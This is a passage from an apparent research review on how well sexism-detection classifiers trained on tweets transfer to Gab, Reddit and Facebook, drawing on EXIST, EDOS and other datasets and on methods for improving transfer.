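Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, labelled each post, and the majority label was used. Two experts then reviewed the close votes and changed the labels of about 10% of the English posts and 14% of the Spanish ones. The organisers used the same guidelines and process for Twitter and Gab, which removes one of the main problems with cross-dataset tests, that the definition of sexism changes between datasets.

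The workers' labels were checked against experts' labels only on tweets. On 200 tweets, the agreement (kappa) between the workers' majority label and the experts' label was 0.74 for Spanish and 0.62 for English. There is no such figure for Gab, where the workers may have missed unfamiliar slang.

### How the Gab posts differ from the tweets

The organisers sorted sexist posts into five types. "Ideology" covers attacks on feminism and denials that inequality exists, and "sexual violence" includes unwanted sexual suggestions as well as threats. These are the test posts from each site, with the types as percentages of the sexist posts:

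| | English tweets | English Gab posts | Spanish tweets | Spanish Gab posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 1,716 | 492 | 1,670 | 490 |
| Sexist | 50% | 61% | 51% | 54% |
| Ideology and inequality | 27% | 33% | 25% | 28% |
| Stereotyping and dominance | 24% | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Objectification | 14% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| Sexual violence | 17% | 16% | 15% | 27% |
| Misogyny and non-sexual violence | 18% | 21% | 23% | 22% |

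The higher share of sexist posts on Gab doesn't show that Gab is more sexist, because the organisers discarded tweets until about half of the rest were sexist but kept nearly all the Gab posts they had labelled. Comparing the two sites would require knowing what share of the tweets was sexist before any were discarded.

The mix of sexism types is similar on Gab and Twitter in English but not in Spanish. Stereotyping makes up 5% of sexist Spanish posts on Gab and 22% of sexist Spanish tweets. The most likely reason is that Gab had few Spanish posts. The search found 1,853 in three years, compared with about 1.36 million in English, and only 38 of the 116 Spanish search terms appeared. If the missing terms included those that tend to bring up stereotypes, the sample would contain few stereotypes regardless of what Spanish speakers on Gab usually write. In English, where 81 of the 109 terms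 appeared, stereotyping is nearly as common on Gab as on Twitter. The organisers acknowledge that the missing terms considerably bias the Gab sample.

The Gab posts also come from an earlier period, August 2016 to August 2019, and the newest is more than a year older than the first training tweet. None of them can mention the pandemic, for instance, a constant subject on Twitter in December 2020. If a classifier did worse on Gab, the cause could be the period rather than the site.

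Using the same search terms on both sites has the opposite effect, because it makes the Gab sample more like the Twitter one. Every Gab post in the test contains an expression that the organisers also searched for on Twitter. A sexist post written in manosphere slang would be in the sample only if it also contained one of those expressions. The test therefore leaves out many of the posts that a classifier trained on tweets would be most likely to miss.

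### What the pooled scores hide

Thirty-one teams entered the yes-or-no task, and the organisers ranked them by accuracy, which is a reasonable measure when about half the posts are sexist. In *Sexism Prediction in Spanish and English Tweets Using Monolingual and Multilingual BERT*, de Paula, da Silva and Schlicht (2021) describe the winning system, which scored 0.780 and combined seven versions of BERT, some of which worked on machine-translated posts. A simple word-counting model scored 0.685, and labelling every post sexist would have scored 0.522.

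The organisers also published rankings by language. The best accuracy was 0.777 in English, by the SINAI-TL team, and 0.794 in Spanish, by de Paula and colleagues. They published no ranking by site, although they said they included Gab to compare sites.

Gab posts make up 22% of the English test set, so a classifier could do much worse on them without lowering the total very much. SINAI-TL's score means that it labelled 1,716 of the 2,208 English posts correctly. The table gives four hypothetical ways to reach exactly that total:

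| Hypothetical case | Tweets labelled correctly, of 1,716 | Gab posts labelled correctly, of 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Better on Gab | 1,304 (0.76) | 412 (0.84) |
| No difference | 1,334 (0.78) | 382 (0.78) |
| Clearly worse on Gab | 1,373 (0.80) | 343 (0.70) |
| Useless on Gab | 1,441 (0.84) | 275 (0.56) |

In the last case, the system would do worse on Gab than a program that labelled every post sexist, which would score 0.61 there. SINAI-TL's number of correct answers happens to equal the number of English tweets in the test, so the arithmetic allows for it being right about every tweet and wrong about every Gab post.

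The team ranking is no better a guide to transfer. A 0.10 drop in a system's accuracy on Gab lowers its English score by only 0.022, which is about the gap between first and tenth place in English. The system that transferred best could easily have finished tenth.

Any team could have calculated its own accuracy on Gab, because the test file gave the source of each post and the organisers released the correct labels after the competition. But few teams seem to have been interested in doing so. In *Transformer Ensembles for Sexism Detection*, Davies, Baldracchi and colleagues (2021) note that all the training texts are tweets and that 982 of the test texts come from Gab, but they chose to ignore the source and break down their results only by language. ODESIA's *Sexism identification*, a public leaderboard for the same task, lists only overall scores.

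### Indirect evidence from other teams

Some teams also published a validation score, measured on training tweets they had set aside to compare models. The official score covers both tweets and Gab posts, so a large drop from the validation score to the official one could mean that the model did badly on Gab.

Schütz, Boeck and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Sexism Detection with Multilingual Transformer Models*, give both scores for two models. So do Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and Plaza (2021), who were also among the organisers, in *A Multi-Task and Multilingual Model for Sexism Identification in Social Networks*. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy on Gab that would explain the whole fall if the model had done as well on the test tweets as on the validation tweets.

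| Model | Team | Validation, tweets only | Official test, both sites | Accuracy on Gab that would explain the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | Schütz and colleagues | 0.800 | 0.718 | 0.44 |
| XLM-R | Schütz and colleagues | 0.799 | 0.775 | 0.69 |
| XLM-T | Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.72 |

Multilingual BERT's accuracy of 0.44 is worse than guessing, so Gab can't plausibly be the whole explanation for its poor result. The model must also have done worse on the new tweets. Schütz and colleagues think it overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training tweets that don't hold for other tweets.

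Gab posts could account for all of the smaller drops in the other two models' scores, but there are other possible causes. The validation tweets were from the same month as the training tweets, while the test tweets were from two months later. Teams also choose the model that does best in validation, which tends to make its validation score a little too high. Either effect could make the test score one or two points lower than the validation score, even if the test had no Gab posts.

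Lopez-Lopez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and Plaza (2021), in *Combining Transformer-Based Models with Traditional Machine Learning Approaches for Sexism Identification*, report that their F1 fell four points in English and one in Spanish. If Gab were the main cause, the fall should probably have been larger in Spanish, since the Spanish Gab posts differ more from the tweets. This is weak evidence against Gab being the main cause, because they used different models for the two languages.

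Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that Gab affected one of their results. In the task of naming the type of sexism, adding another set of Spanish tweets to the training data had helped in validation but not in the official test. They thought this could be because sexism on Gab is more aggressive. The labels support that explanation only in Spanish, where the two violent or hateful types make up 49% of the sexist Gab posts and 38% of the sexist tweets. In English the figures are 37% and 35%.

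None of these five teams reported its accuracy on Gab. Some of the other 26 may have in their own papers, but the organisers' overview mentions no such result.

### The one comparison by site

Kalra and Zubiaga (2021), in *Sexism Identification in Tweets and Gabs using Deep Neural Networks*, directly compared the two sites using the English half of the data. Their best model passed BERT's representation of each post through filters that detect patterns in sequences of four, six or eight words. Its average accuracy over five training runs was 0.762, slightly below SINAI-TL's 0.777.

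| Task | Correct on tweets | Correct on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 77% | 77% |
| Type of sexism, or not sexist | 61% | 58% |

On the yes-or-no task, the model's equal scores on the two sites may hide a slight loss on Gab. The model labelled 85% of sexist texts correctly but only 69% of non-sexist ones, so it should score higher on Gab, where more of the test posts are sexist. If these rates were the same on both sites, its accuracy would be about 0.77 on the tweets and 0.79 on the Gab posts. The shortfall on Gab is roughly ten posts, which could easily be chance. With only 492 Gab posts, the true difference in accuracy between the sites could be about four points in either direction.

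The three-point gap on the second task probably comes from Gab's larger share of sexist posts, not from how people write there. The model for that task correctly classified 73% of non-sexist texts, but only 35% to 54% of the texts of each sexist type. Applying the model's overall success rate for each label to the mix of labels on each site gives 61% for tweets and 58% for Gab, the same as the actual scores.

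Kalra and Zubiaga's result is good evidence against a large loss of accuracy in this test. A drop from 0.80 on tweets to 0.70 on Gab, as in the hypothetical case above, would have been far too large to be chance. But the result covers one type of model in one language, and the shared search terms may have made the transfer easy.

In their error analysis, 86% of the 163 test texts that mentioned feminism or feminists were sexist, but the model labelled 97% of the texts sexist, including 22 of the 23 that were not. It also wrongly flagged 43% of the non-sexist texts that contained words such as "woman" or "girl". A model that relies on such words can be equally accurate on two sites if the organisers used the same words to collect posts from both. It could still fail on a random sample of Gab posts, where the words might be rarer or appear in different contexts.

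Gab allowed posts of up to 3,000 characters and Twitter 280, but Kalra and Zubiaga also suggest that the greater length of Gab posts did not affect the model. The test could hardly have detected such an effect. Only 24 of the 2,208 English test texts were longer than 500 characters, so nearly all the Gab posts were about as short as tweets.

Nobody in the competition trained a model on Gab posts, so even a complete set of scores by site could not show how much accuracy the systems lost by training on tweets. The labelled Gab posts, 492 in English and 490 in Spanish, are too few to train a model that could be fairly compared with one trained on about 3,500 tweets.

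### Gab in later editions

In 2022 the organisers moved the Gab posts into the training data instead of repeating the test (Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2022, *Overview of EXIST 2022*). Teams could train on all the 2021 data, including the 982 Gab posts, about 9% of the total. All 1,058 posts in the new test set were tweets from January 2022. Six trained annotators, three women and three men, labelled these tweets in place of the crowdworkers.

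The organisers wanted to let teams examine whether posts from a site without content control improved their systems. Unlike the question in 2021, this one is about whether Gab posts help a classifier on Twitter. It can't be answered from the overview either, because the overview doesn't compare systems trained with and without the Gab posts.

The change in scores between the two years doesn't show whether the Gab posts were harder to classify either. The second year's tests had no Gab posts in either language. The best English accuracy rose from 0.777 to 0.842, as one might expect if the Gab posts had been difficult, but the best Spanish accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.780. The annotators, the period and the models also changed.

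The 2022 organisers noticed that the most successful teams used language models already trained on large numbers of tweets. They suggested that a classifier benefits from training on text from the same site as the test data. Because the test set contained only tweets, teams had no reason to worry that this specialisation would make their systems worse on other sites.

In 2023 the organisers put together a new collection of tweets, and no edition since has included Gab. Later editions added memes and then TikTok videos, which allowed a new kind of transfer test, with a change of medium as well as source. For the 2025 edition, Chopard and Rawlings (2025), in *Generalizable BERT-Based Cross-Media Sexism Classification*, trained models only on the text of tweets, as in 2021, and applied them to text taken from memes and videos. They report that their model for the yes-or-no task did well on tweets,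 memes and videos, and that a second model, which identified the intention behind a sexist post, did well on tweets and memes.

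## Tests that involve Reddit and Facebook

Sexism classifiers trained on tweets score much lower on datasets that include Reddit posts, though part of the drop would probably occur even if every post came from Twitter. In the clearest published experiment, a model's macro F1 fell from 0.89 on new posts from the collection it was trained on to an average of 0.58 on four other datasets. The evidence on Facebook is more limited. The most useful tests of transfer between Facebook and Twitter measured hate speech and aggression, and a classifier can detect both well while missing most sexism.

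### Two datasets with Reddit posts

Guest and colleagues published 6,567 labels for about 6,400 Reddit posts and comments from February to May 2020. They began with 12 subreddits that earlier research had identified as misogynistic, including r/TheRedPill and r/MensRights, and added 22 that the moderators of those forums recommended. Some of these only discuss women or criticize misogyny, such as r/AskFeminists and r/exredpill, a support group for people who have left r/TheRedPill. Every week for 11 weeks, the researchers saved the full discussions under the 20 most popular posts in each subreddit. The 71 subreddits they chose at random for contrast supplied 16% of the entries.

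The discussions were selected by popularity, not by keyword search, so most entries are harmless. Only 699 of the labels (10.6%) are for misogyny. Annotators read each entry after the conversation that led up to it, and this context sometimes determined the label. For example, one comment mocks "the hamster" in "their little widdle tiny brains", and only the earlier comments show that "their" refers to women. A classifier that receives the comment alone lacks the information needed to identify its target.

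The EDOS posts all date from August 2016 to October 2018. Kirk and colleagues avoided Twitter deliberately, because they thought that research based on it lacked variety in the forms and severity of sexism. They listed 81 subreddits likely to contain sexist comments and kept the 24 with at least 100,000 comments, so that the slang of a few tiny forums wouldn't dominate. From these they drew 250,000 comments for each of the four main manosphere groups. They also drew a million Gab posts at random. Six methods then selected 10,000 posts from each site for labelling:

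| How the posts were selected | Posts per site |
|---|---|
| They contain a sexist keyword, such as a gendered slur | 1,000 |
| They contain a sexist keyword and a topical word such as "she" | 1,000 |
| They are spread evenly over the toxicity scores from Perspective | 1,000 |
| They are spread evenly over the scores from the researchers' own sexism classifier | 1,000 |
| Perspective and the sexism classifier disagree sharply about them | 1,000 |
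| They contain a topical word and were chosen with other Perspective scores, such as sexual explicitness | 5,000 |

Twitter data influenced which posts were included in EDOS, although the posts themselves come from other platforms. Kirk and colleagues trained their own sexism classifier on seven existing datasets, at least five of which contain tweets. They used this classifier, trained largely on Twitter data, to help choose a fifth of the posts in EDOS. Half of those are posts on which it disagreed with Perspective, so at least one of the two classifiers was probably wrong. A classifier trained on similar tweets may do worse on these posts than on ordinary ones from the same forums.

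The two datasets also differ, although both contain Reddit comments. EDOS annotators saw each comment in isolation, and 24% of the dataset's posts are sexist. The Reddit comments in EDOS were at least a year older than Guest and colleagues' and all came from manosphere subreddits or forums that debate them. A model trained on Reddit comments from one dataset could therefore lose accuracy on Reddit comments from the other.

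### What systems scored on EDOS

The final ranking for the yes-or-no task lists 84 teams, with a median macro F1 of 0.832. The organisers' baseline, a language model similar to BERT called DeBERTa that they trained on the labelled posts, scored 0.824. The winning team combined two large models and trained them further on unlabelled Reddit and Gab posts. It scored 0.875, only 0.05 above the baseline.

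Scores have hardly changed since. *Explaining Matters* (2025) reports 0.877 for a system trained with additional examples of the rarer types of sexism, written by GPT-4o. Labelling mistakes probably explain little of the remaining error. Two of the EDOS organisers read 100 of the 162 test posts that all ten leading systems got wrong, and judged that 24 were mislabelled. If those 100 are typical, about 40 of the 162 are mislabelled, which is 1% of the 4,000 test posts.

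The scores pool Reddit and Gab, so they don't show which site was harder. Calculating separate scores would require knowing which site each labelled post came from. The organisers also released a million unlabelled posts from each site, so it may be possible to recover the source by matching the labelled posts against these.

About 10% of entries used labelled data from outside the competition, and a few teams used tweets. *LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) describes a system that used several Twitter datasets and Guest and colleagues' Reddit data for extra training. Results from such a system can show whether tweets help a model that already has thousands of Reddit and Gab posts, but not how well the model would do if trained on tweets alone.

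### Does leaving Twitter change the errors?

Kirk and colleagues noticed that the leading EDOS systems made different mistakes from systems in HatEval, the 2019 competition on hateful tweets. In HatEval, 89% of the errors made by the top three systems were false alarms. In EDOS, 62% of the errors shared by the top ten systems were sexist posts they missed. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtle and varied sexism in EDOS, which often shares no keywords with open abuse.

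If subtlety is the reason, the systems should miss subtle types of sexism more often than blatant ones. The published figures allow a check:

| Type of sexism in EDOS | Test posts | Missed by all ten systems | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and encouragement of harm | 89 | 9 | 10% |
| Derogation (open insults and demeaning claims) | 454 | 34 | 7% |
| Animosity (subtle sexism and casual slurs) | 333 | 41 | 12% |
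| Prejudiced discussion (defending or denying discrimination) | 94 | 16 | 17% |

The pattern partly supports the explanation. All ten systems missed prejudiced discussion more than twice as often as derogation, and missed animosity more often too. But they also missed threats slightly more often than insults, although threats are usually explicit. That difference could be chance, because they missed only nine threats.

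Subtlety also explains only a small part of the balance between misses and false alarms. If the systems had missed every type as rarely as they missed derogation, they would have shared about 73 misses instead of 100. They would still have shared 62 false alarms, so misses would still make up 54% of the shared errors.

Evidence from Reddit is less favourable. Guest and colleagues found that their model missed implicit and explicit misogynistic insults at roughly similar rates. It even missed six entries containing "whore" and five containing "bitch".

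Their results also suggest a simpler reason for the contrast with HatEval. They trained BERT twice on the same Reddit entries, once normally and once with extra weight on the rare misogynistic class:

| Version of BERT | Missed misogyny | False alarms | Misses as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | about 72 | about 15 | 83% |
| Extra weight on misogyny | 51 | 86 | 37% |

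Changing one training setting reversed the balance between misses and false alarms, even though the site, posts and labels stayed the same. A model can miss fewer sexist posts by labelling more posts as sexist, but it then raises more false alarms. Readers can therefore learn little about the posts from this balance unless the systems were tuned in the same way.

The share of sexist posts in the training data has a similar effect. A model trained on few sexist examples predicts the label less often. About 42% of HatEval's English tweets were hateful, while 24% of EDOS posts were sexist, so one would expect systems trained on EDOS to miss more sexist posts.

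EDOS and HatEval also treat slurs differently. EDOS counts a casual gendered slur as sexist even when the writer isn't attacking a woman, and such slurs make up 19% of its sexist posts. HatEval's annotators were asked to label hatred, so they could mark a tweet containing the same word as harmless. A model that flagged every slur would often be right on EDOS but raise false alarms on HatEval.

Finally, the HatEval percentage covers all the errors of three systems, while the EDOS percentage covers only the posts that all ten systems misclassified. This difference probably matters least, because one team's full results show the same tendency. Roy and Shrivastava (2023), in *Attention at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, report a system that missed 346 sexist posts and raised 121 false alarms, so 74% of its errors were misses.

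The comparison with HatEval is therefore weak evidence that sexism on Reddit and Gab is subtler than sexism on Twitter. The organisers' error analysis is more informative about what a classifier would need to learn. They found that the sexist posts missed by every leading system included jokes, backhanded compliments, irony, slang and less common insults such as "hag". The false alarms included posts that objected to sexism, neutral descriptions of MGTOW, and criticism of one woman's behaviour. Classifying some of these posts requires knowledge of a community, while others would be difficult on any site.

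### From tweets to Reddit

Two experiments by overlapping groups of researchers come closest to testing transfer from Twitter to Reddit. Both trained classifiers on the data of Samory and colleagues, which are mostly tweets, and tested them on the same four English datasets:

| Test dataset | Where the texts come from | Number | Labelled sexist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST 2021, English training set | Twitter | 3,436 | 48% |
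| Guest and colleagues | Reddit | 6,555 | 11% |
| EDOS | Reddit and Gab | 20,000 | 24% |
| HateCheck, cases about women | Sentences written to test hate speech classifiers | 509 | 73% |

Birkenmaier, Roth and Sen (2024), in *From Measurement Instruments to Data*, trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 1,938 texts, half of them sexist. They also trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older and simpler type of model. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to classify each text as sexist or non-sexist, with no training on the labelled tweets. The scores are macro F1:

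| Model | From: labelled training data | To: new texts from the same collection | To: the four other datasets, on average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Samory and colleagues, mostly tweets | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| SVM | Samory and colleagues, mostly tweets | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

RoBERTa's score of 0.58 is poor. A program that always answered "not sexist" would average 0.36 on these four datasets, so RoBERTa achieved about a third of the possible improvement over that baseline.

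The average doesn't show how much worse RoBERTa did on Reddit, because only two of the four datasets contain Reddit posts. Of the other two, one is from Twitter and one contains sentences that nobody posted. RoBERTa could have averaged 0.58 by scoring 0.58 on all four datasets, or by scoring 0.70 on those two and 0.46 on the two with Reddit posts.

The fall from 0.89 also overstates the loss from training on tweets, because the new datasets are harder. Half the texts in the original test were sexist, and the different shares in the new datasets would have lowered RoBERTa's average to about 0.85 even if its error rates had stayed the same. Models trained on the new datasets score about 0.82 on EDOS (DeBERTa), 0.69 on Guest and colleagues' data (BERT) and 0.76 on EXIST (accuracy, for Kalra and Zubiaga's model), an average of 0.76. Compared with that average, RoBERTa's loss is about 0.18 rather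 than 0.31.

This is a rough estimate. It leaves out HateCheck, which has no training set. The models trained on the target data also usually had more examples (EDOS alone supplies 14,000), so some of the 0.18 may be due to training set size.

GPT-4o's results suggest that the change of site explains only part of the remaining drop. Nobody had fine-tuned GPT-4o on these tweets, yet its score fell by exactly as much as RoBERTa's. The prompt gave no definition of sexism, so GPT-4o applied the same general understanding to datasets with different rules. EXIST and EDOS, for instance, label posts criticising sexism differently, so a model that classified them consistently would be marked wrong in one of the two datasets. RoBERTa had the same problem because it had learned one team's definition.

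However, some of the datasets may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, found that an earlier model, ChatGPT, did well on older sexism datasets but poorly on EDOS, which was then new, compared with models they had trained themselves. They suspected that ChatGPT had been trained on the older datasets. If GPT-4o was also trained on Samory and colleagues' tweets, its score of 0.91 is too high and its true fall is smaller. More of RoBERTa's fall would then be due to RoBERTa's training data.

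Sen and colleagues tested each of the four datasets separately, but they show the scores in a chart without exact figures. They do give one precise measure of transfer, which uses the model's confidence as well as its answers. For each post they calculated:

information = log₂(probability of the correct label given the text) − log₂(probability of the correct label given no text)

A positive result means that the post's text helped the model predict the label. Models trained on the original data, which is mostly tweets, averaged −0.05 bits across the other sexism datasets, so the text made their predictions slightly worse on average.

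That sounds worse than it is, because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The training data were balanced, so a model given no text assigns each label a probability of about 0.5. Compared with that baseline, a model that always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 gains 0.85 bits when it is right and loses 2.32 when it is wrong, so it must be right 73% of the time to reach zero. The tweet-trained models may therefore have classified most posts correctly but assigned far too high a probability to their wrong labels. Such overconfidence is a serious fault for a moderator who wants to review only the posts with high scores. Adding edited tweets to the training data, a method for improving transfer, raised the average to 0.10.

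One experiment suggests that more training data of the same kind wouldn't help classifiers much on new datasets. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on a mixture of EDOS and Samory and colleagues' data, then tested it on the EXIST tweets and Guest and colleagues' Reddit entries. Removing a random half of the 23,541 training posts made no significant difference to performance on the mixture itself, and the trend was similar on the other two datasets. The training mixture already contained both Reddit posts and tweets, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer from one site to another.

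Performance fell sharply in these experiments, but in the EXIST test on Gab, where the search terms and labelling rules stayed the same, one model was equally accurate on both sites. This contrast fits the earlier evidence that how researchers build a dataset affects transfer more than the site does. Establishing whether that holds for Reddit would require comparing Reddit posts and tweets that were labelled together.

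### Misogyny on Facebook

The best available dataset for comparing misogyny on Facebook with other sites is in Danish. Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski (2021) collected posts from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit for *Annotating Online Misogyny*. They wanted the data to reflect the sites Danes use, of which Facebook is the most popular, Twitter is second and Reddit is well behind. They searched for slurs, hashtags and general words such as "women", looked through the profiles of relevant users, and gathered comments from the social media pages of public media.

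Six women and two men with varied backgrounds annotated the posts. They met weekly to discuss disagreements, and two or three of them labelled each post in the early rounds. Later they worked independently, with pairs of annotators sharing 15% of the posts so that the researchers could check agreement. They labelled 7,500 of about 27,900 posts abusive and 2,000 (7%) misogynistic.

About 1,300 of the misogynistic posts, nearly two thirds, fall under "neosexism", the belief that women have already achieved equality and have no good reason to complain. In one example, the writer politely asks for research showing that childbirth is why mothers miss out on promotions. A classifier that relies on insults would miss such a post, and a human reader might take it for a sincere question. In EDOS, by contrast, 10% of sexist posts deny or defend discrimination.

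The Danish figures combine three sites, so they don't show that Facebook has more neosexism than Reddit or Gab. Zeinert and colleagues link neosexism to Danish culture, and the sampling may also matter, since comments on news pages are likely to include arguments about equality.

The Danish data are more suitable for a transfer test than most pairs of datasets because the same guidelines covered all three sites. Researchers could train a model on the tweets and test it on the Facebook comments, if they knew the source of each post. They would still have to check whether the search methods had found similar posts on each site. A search that works on Twitter can return almost nothing elsewhere, even when the subject and the definition of misogyny are similar. *BiaSWE*, the Swedish dataset, adapted the Danish search terms for the Flashback forum and dropped every hashtag except #MeToo because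 people rarely use hashtags there.

In 2020 Bhattacharya and colleagues published a dataset of more than 20,000 comments in Bangla, Hindi and Indian English, labelled for both misogyny and aggression. The comments come from YouTube, so the dataset is not evidence about Facebook.

Gajewska's Polish experiment therefore comes closest to measuring how well misogyny detection transfers to Facebook, although the detection target changed from general harm to misogyny at the same time as the site changed.

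### Hate speech and aggression on Facebook

Two competitions in 2018 tested transfer between Facebook and Twitter more directly, though neither was about sexism. The first was HaSpeeDe, an Italian competition on hate speech. Its organisers provided 3,000 Facebook comments and 3,000 tweets for training, and another 1,000 of each for testing. Teams built systems for all four combinations of training and test site.

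The second competition, at the TRAC workshop, was about aggression. The organisers gave teams about 15,000 Facebook posts and comments in English and a similar number in Hindi, and asked them to classify new texts as openly aggressive, covertly aggressive or not aggressive. Each language had one test set from Facebook and a surprise set from Twitter.

The table gives the best result in each test and includes the Polish experiment. The TRAC scores are weighted F1, which gives more weight to larger classes, so they aren't comparable with the macro F1 scores in the other rows.

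| Language and subject | From | To | Score | Best score when trained on the target site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, hate speech | Facebook | Twitter | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Italian, hate speech | Twitter | Facebook | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| English, aggression | Facebook | Twitter | 0.60 | not tested |
| Hindi, aggression | Facebook | Twitter | 0.50 | not tested |
| Polish, general harm to misogyny | Wykop | Facebook | 0.57 | 0.75 |

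The Italian results are the most informative because they compare training data from both sites on the same test posts. Training on the other site's posts lowered scores by 0.15 on tweets and 0.13 on Facebook comments, so neither site was clearly the better source of training data. A team that knows only its system's score on the site it was trained on would see a bigger difference between the two directions. The best score fell by 0.17 when systems trained on Facebook were tested on Twitter, but by only 0.10 in the other direction, largely because the Facebook comments were easier to classify.

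Even here, the two sets of data differed in more than the site they came from. Separate research groups had collected and labelled the tweets and the Facebook comments. About half the comments were hateful, compared with a third of the tweets. The tweets were about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, while the comments covered a wider range of targets. A model trained on the tweets would therefore have had few examples of some kinds of hate that appeared on Facebook, even if people wrote the same way on both sites.

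For aggression, the best English score was 0.64 on Facebook and 0.60 on Twitter. In Hindi, the best score fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The organisers supplied no Twitter training data, so the larger Hindi drop may only mean that the Hindi tweets were harder to classify. Still, the training site, the labels and the competing methods were much the same in both languages, so the contrast is a reason not to apply one language's result to another.

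None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how well sexism classifiers transfer. Hate speech against immigrants and open aggression use many words that are recognisably hostile on any site, whereas misogyny can be polite, as the Danish data show. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's Wikipedia model, for example, caught nearly all abusive tweets but missed most of the sexist ones. A classifier that loses 0.15 in detecting Italian hate speech could therefore lose much more in detecting sexist comments on the same pages.

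## What improves transfer: data, adaptation and large language models

The most reliable way to improve a classifier on a new site is to label some posts from that site and train on them. Even a hundred or so labeled posts can help. Methods that need no new labels usually help less, although giving a large language model a written definition of sexism looks promising. Most of the evidence is indirect, because it comes from classifiers for abuse or cyberbullying, or from sexism classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset.

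A classifier can lose accuracy on a new site because the wording, the base rate or the meaning of the label changes. Most methods address only one of these problems:

| Method | What it needs from the target site | Wording | Base rate | Meaning of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add labelled posts from the target site | A few hundred labels | Yes | Only if the posts are a random sample | Yes |
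| Add labelled posts from other sources | Nothing | Partly | No | No |
| Continue pre-training | Many unlabelled posts | Partly | No | No |
| Train for features shared by several sites | Nothing | Partly | No | No |
| Align the two sites' posts | Unlabelled posts | Partly | No, and it can make this worse | No |
| Prompt a large language model | The labelling rules | Partly | No | Partly |
| Adjust the decision threshold | An estimate of the base rate, or some labels | No | Yes | No |

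### More varied labelled data

In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2024) tested whether the variety of training data matters more than the amount. They collected 28,000 tweets addressed to four groups of public figures in Britain: male footballers, female footballers, male members of parliament (MPs) and female MPs. Annotators labelled each tweet as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. The labels cover abuse of any kind, not sexism specifically, and all the data come from Twitter.

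Each group had 3,000 tweets for training, 3,000 for testing and 1,000 for choosing settings. The researchers trained the language model DeBERTa on every combination of groups, then tested each version on all 12,000 test tweets.

| Groups in the training data | Training tweets | Macro F1 on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 3,000 | 0.612 to 0.676 |
| Men and women from one profession | 6,000 | 0.667 to 0.675 |
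| One group of footballers and one of MPs | 3,000 | 0.654 to 0.708 |
| One group of footballers and one of MPs | 6,000 | 0.718 to 0.723 |
| All four groups | 3,000 | 0.701 |
| All four groups | 12,000 | 0.731 |

When the training data included all four groups, quadrupling the number of tweets raised the score by only 0.03. Three of the four models trained on 3,000 tweets from both professions scored higher than every model trained on 6,000 tweets from one profession.

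These scores don't show that varied data help with groups a model has never seen, because the model trained on all four groups had examples from each group in the test. A stricter comparison uses the same test tweets and changes only the training data:

| Test tweets | Trained on the same groups | Trained on the other two groups | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPs | 0.682 | 0.576 | 0.106 |
| Footballers | 0.654 | 0.560 | 0.094 |
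| Men | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.028 |
| Women | 0.722 | 0.724 | none |

Changing the profession of the people addressed lowered the score by about 0.10, while changing their sex lowered it little or not at all. This does not show that a classifier trained on abuse of men can detect sexism. Only 43 of the 3,000 test tweets to female footballers were abusive, and an unknown share of those were sexist, so a model could miss all the sexist ones without much effect on its overall score.

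Williams and colleagues also took models trained on one group and gradually added tweets from another. In almost every case, adding 125 tweets noticeably improved the results on the new group, and adding more than 500 brought little further gain. With three annotators per post, 500 posts would require 1,500 judgements, compared with 42,000 for the EDOS training set.

Finding suitable posts may take more work than labelling them. The researchers had selected training tweets that were likely to be abusive, so a set of 125 would typically include 20 to 42 abusive ones. On a site where 1% of posts are sexist, a random sample would need 2,000 to 4,200 posts to contain as many. Targeted searches take less work, but they change the proportion of sexist posts in the sample and can introduce the same shortcuts as other keyword searches.

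If labels from the target site are unavailable, data from several other sources may still help. *Mario at EXIST 2025* (Tian, Trippas and Rizoiu, 2025) cites a study by Yuan and Rizoiu that trained one model on several hate speech datasets and tested it on a dataset it had not seen. The model performed substantially better than models trained less broadly.

The best evidence on misogyny comes from Polish. Gajewska tested HerBERT-Guard, a Polish model already trained to recognise harmful content, on her Facebook comments. Without any training on those comments, it scored 0.686, compared with 0.568 for her Wykop-trained model and 0.753 for the model trained on the comments. It therefore closed nearly two thirds of the gap between them. However, another safety model, Bielik-Guard, gained much less, so a developer would need to test such a model on the target site before relying on it.

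Language models can also write extra training posts. *Explaining Matters* used GPT-4o to rewrite sexist EDOS posts in the slang and casual style of Reddit and Gab. On the yes-or-no task, three models combined scored 0.860 without these posts and 0.878 with them. Adding definitions of the types of sexism to GPT-4o's instructions made no real difference on that task, but it raised the score for identifying 11 types from 0.560 to 0.602.

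A researcher with only labelled tweets could use the same technique to rewrite them in the style of another site. That might help with differences in wording, and instructions based on the new site's rules could help with differences in what the label means. The EDOS results don't show whether this would work, because the original training posts already came from the sites used in the test.

### Continued pre-training on unlabelled posts

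In continued pre-training, researchers take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on posts from the target site. They hide some of the words, and the model learns to predict them from the rest of the post. In *Explaining Matters*, researchers hid 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the 2 million unlabelled EDOS posts and made ten training passes through the collection. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled posts as usual.

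The method needs no new labels because the model learns by predicting words hidden from the text. It can teach a model that "femoid" appears in the same contexts as "woman", but not which posts annotators would call sexist or how common those posts are.

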